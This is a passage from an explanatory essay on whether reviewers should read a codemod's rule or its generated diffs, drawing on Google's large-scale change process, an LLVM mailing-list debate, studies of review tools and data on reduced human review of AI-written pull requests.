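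If a team groups its diffs, it should probably use a fixed program to do so. Corchero and colleagues first had a model sort Bloomberg's repositories into types, but the same package could end up in a different group on each run, so they replaced the model with a registry lookup.

### How Google reviews large changes

Google faced this problem long before language models could write code. *Large-Scale Automated Refactoring Using ClangMR* (Wright, Jasper and colleagues, 2013) introduced a tool that runs transforms across the company's C++ code. The tool combines Clang, a compiler framework that supplies syntax trees and types, with MapReduce, a system for spreading work over many computers.

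Wright's *Large-Scale Changes* describes how Google reviews the intention behind a change made with tools like this before any edits are made. Whoever proposes the change writes a short document giving the reason for it, its likely size and answers to questions reviewers might ask. The owners of the affected library give their opinion, and a committee of about a dozen experienced engineers comments on the plan. The committee rarely turns anything down, but it has rejected a few changes as dangerous and others as not worth the trouble, such as converting British spellings to American ones.

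Once the author has produced the edits, a system called Rosie splits them into small pieces and tests each piece separately. Google now asks the people who own the code to review a piece only when their knowledge of that code is necessary. The other pieces go to a "global approver", one person who knows the language or library and has discussed the change with its author. Many first-time authors expect local owners to review every piece, but Wright reports that these owners trusted the authors too much and gave the changes only a cursory review.

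The global approver doesn't read every diff. They check the rule's output with a separate set of pattern-based tools that automatically approve expected edits. They then read the few that remain, which are usually the result of merge conflicts or tool failures.

For the logging change, the second rule might approve any diff that replaces `warn` with `warning` in a call starting with `logging.` and changes nothing else. That would catch damage the engine did to the surrounding code, but it would also approve the forestry call, because it relies on the same text as the original rule. A better check would use different information, for instance approving an edit only if the file imports `logging` and never assigns anything else to that name.

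Google's method is evidence that a company can make thousands of these changes a day without people reading them all. But most of the changes barely affect what a program does, the tests are extensive, and Wright gives no error rates, so it isn't evidence that reading the transform catches more mistakes than reading the diffs. Google's rule of thumb is that its tools are worth learning for changes with more than 500 edits. That threshold is well above the break-even points of 61 to 91 sites, but it includes the effort of learning the tools and making the change.

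### A disagreement at LLVM

In 2017, developers of LLVM, the compiler project that Clang belongs to, argued about what to review when a tool cleans up the whole codebase. One such cleanup changed older C++ loops into a shorter form:

```cpp
for (auto it = jobs.begin(); it != jobs.end(); ++it) { ... }   // before
for (auto &job : jobs) { ... }                                 // after
```

The old loop looks up the end of `jobs` on every pass, whereas the new one looks it up only once. This matters only if the loop body adds or removes jobs, in which case the new version can skip some or run past the end.

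In *Widescale clang-tidy (or similar) based cleanup*, Blaikie (2017) gives loops like this as a reason to review the tool first. He wanted an email describing the kind of change, with its corner cases and assumptions, so that he wouldn't have to search every changed line for dangerous cases. He thought it was "not a bad idea to review the automation before applying it". Adrian Prantl thought diffs would be easy enough to skim if each patch contained only one kind of change, and that a reader could spot where the tool had made the code worse. Mehdi Amini objected to requiring advance review at all, because the project was already short of reviewers.

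Blaikie's example supports reading the codemod. A reviewer can check once whether the tool skips loops that alter the list they are looping over, and the answer covers every loop. With the diffs, they would have to read each loop's body, including unchanged lines that the diff might leave out. Prantl's approach is better for finding problems that nobody thought to check for, such as a new loop that is harder to read than the old one.

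### What experiments with people show

There seems to be no published experiment comparing people who review a codemod with people who review its diffs. The closest is probably a test of Critics, a tool for reviewing repetitive changes. Zhang, Song and Kim point out in *Critics* that reviewers can't use ordinary diffs to answer questions such as whether similar code elsewhere should have changed too.

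With Critics, the reviewer selects one edit in a diff, and the tool turns it into a template. The reviewer then makes the template more general, much as a rule's author replaces specific code with metavariables. The tool lists the edits that fit the template and flags places that look like mistakes. *Interactive Code Review for Systematic Changes* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2015) reports a study in which 12 people reviewed changes with Critics and with the standard diff viewer in the code editor Eclipse. They answered questions about the changes 47.3% more accurately and in 31.9% less time with Critics. Six engineers at Salesforce also tried it on their own team's changes, and all of them wanted it in their usual review tools.

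This study supports giving reviewers a pattern and a search for exceptions along with the diffs. It is weaker evidence about finished rules written by a model, because the participants built the templates themselves, which probably helped them understand the changes. The tool's developers also ran the study, which was small.

A study of a different task suggests that many people prefer concrete examples to reading a program. Mayer, Soares and colleagues, in *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example*, tested a tool that writes small programs to extract data from text files. In 2015, 29 people, nearly all with some programming experience, showed the tool examples of what they wanted. Each person worked on three files, with a different interface for each:

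- a basic version that highlighted the extracted data
- the basic version plus a description of the program in English, with alternatives for each part
- the basic version plus questions about specific pieces of text that possible programs would treat differently

People made fewer errors with either the program description or the questions, and took no longer, though the evidence was weaker for the description (p = 0.06) than for the questions (p = 0.01). Only 13 of the 29 people opened the description when they had it, while 27 used the questions. Mayer and colleagues suspect the description may have helped partly because people spent more time looking at the screen and noticed more errors.

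Their questions would be easy to adapt to codemods. A tool could run both the strict logging rule and a looser one that accepts any object before `.warn`, then ask the reviewer about a line where the results differ, for example whether `log.warn("disk is full")` should change. It might then ask about `warnings.warn("old setting")`. The two answers would settle most of the rule's scope without the reviewer having to read either pattern.

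### Reviewers who can't read the rule

There is only weak evidence that short rules in specialized languages are easier to read than ordinary code. *Traceability and Reuse Mechanisms, the most important Properties of Model Transformation Languages* (2023) describes an experiment by Hebig and colleagues (2018) in which students had to understand, modify and write programs that turn one design diagram into another. The programs were in ATL or QVT-O, two languages designed for this task, or in the general-purpose language Xtend. According to the paper, the results showed no clear advantage for the specialized languages.

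A two-line Comby rule is surely easier to read than a Java visitor. But Allain and colleagues say that Comby, ast-grep and GritQL often have a steep learning curve, and that GritQL may be excessive for simple replacements. These languages also have traps that beginners could easily miss. For example, an ast-grep pattern with `$ARG` as the only argument skips calls with two arguments.

It isn't known whether reviewers tend to approve rules they can't read. They might trust the author and approve the rule anyway, as Google's local owners tended to do with large changes. This seems more likely when the rule is short and the sample diffs look right. Reviewers might instead ask for help, which takes time. *An exploratory study on confusion in code reviews* (Ebert, Castor and colleagues, 2021) notes that confusion can worsen the delays that code review causes.

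Showing people the code doesn't ensure that they understand it. Microsoft added an option to display the program behind a data extraction tool after expert users complained that they couldn't see how it worked. Mayer and colleagues quote one expert's reaction: "If you can understand this, you're a better person than I am."

An English description would help, but a model that misunderstands the change may write a wrong rule and a matching wrong description. It is safer to show the reviewer five lines of code and ask what the rule will do to each before running it. For the logging rule, one of the lines could be `audit_logging.warn(entry)`, which Comby changes unexpectedly. A reviewer who gets several wrong should rely on diffs and tests instead of approving the rule from its text, or pass the review to someone who knows the language.

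### Attention to AI-written changes

Some AI-written code seems to get little human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests in 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organizations that work on AI. About 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use had a formal review by someone other than the author. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. The review rate was below 30% for "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once.

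Human reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines over the period. They may have been paying less attention, but these figures measure only whether a review took place and how much people wrote. A good review of a codemod's output might be a single comment about the rule and none on the diffs. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) therefore uses a more informative measure that separates comments that evaluate the code from those that don't.

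Neither kind of measure shows how many mistakes reviewers catch. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled studies of fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. It also asks which evidence, such as logs of the checks a change has passed, would help reviewers of AI-written code.

### Checkers and model reviewers

Ordinary programs can check all 1,000 diffs as reliably as 60. They can confirm that each file still parses, that nothing outside the call has changed and that the file imports `logging`. A type checker would also report that a `HarvestMonitor` has no `warning` method, if it could infer the object's type.

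A model reviewer can read everything too, since 4,000 lines is a small amount for a current model. The estimate of review effort therefore applies mainly to people. If a model opens each file and looks up what `logging` refers to, it could well find the forestry call. If it also wrongly flagged 2% of the correct edits, a person would have 21 diffs to read instead of 1,000. But the person might assume the other 979 are correct because the model didn't flag them. A reviewing model may make the same mistake as the model that wrote the rule, particularly if they are the same model.

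Past research on AI reviewers is mixed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* reports that an analysis of more than 22,000 AI-written comments found developers were more likely to act on comments with concrete code suggestions. Other studies found that AI reviewers could reduce manual effort but sometimes added comments without making reviews faster.

A model could also look for weaknesses in the rule itself. A team might ask it for 20 short programs that the rule would handle badly, then run the rule on them. For the logging rule, a good answer would include a bare `warn` call, an unrelated object called `logging`, and a function with a similar name. The engine's output shows what the rule does to each program, so the reviewer doesn't have to trust the model's opinion. If the model misses a problem, the team is no worse off, as long as it doesn't treat the 20 programs as a complete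 list.

### The missing experiment

A direct test of the two kinds of review would start with codemods that contain known faults. Some would change the wrong code, some would miss a common variant, some would do exactly what they say but not what the task requires, and some would be correct. Professional developers would have the same description of the task and the same time limit, and the experimenters would randomly assign them one of these:

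- the codemod alone
- all its diffs
- the codemod and 60 random diffs
- the codemod and a few diffs of each shape

The experiment should vary the number of sites, perhaps using 30, 300 and 3,000, because the cost model predicts little benefit from the codemod at 30. It should include a short rule and a longer transform, and record how well each participant already knew the language. Some faults should affect only a rare code pattern, because almost any sample would expose a fault in a common one.

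The main measures would be how many faults participants found, how often they rejected correct codemods, and how long they took. To test understanding separately, participants could predict what the codemod would do to new code. Kramer and colleagues proposed something similar in 2016 for languages that transform design diagrams, using a questionnaire scored by correct answers and time. Nobody had yet used it when *Advantages and Disadvantages of (Dedicated) Model Transformation Languages* (2022) described it.

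The study would have to be much larger than the one on Critics. If reviewers found a fault 50% of the time with one method and 70% with another, detecting the difference reliably would take about 93 reviews per method. Each participant could review several codemods, so the study wouldn't necessarily require hundreds of people.

Another group should review direct edits with the same number of mistakes, scattered across the sites. Neither this group nor the group reviewing the codemod's diffs would have read the codemod, so if people did better with the codemod's diffs, the reason would be that the codemod's mistakes follow a pattern.
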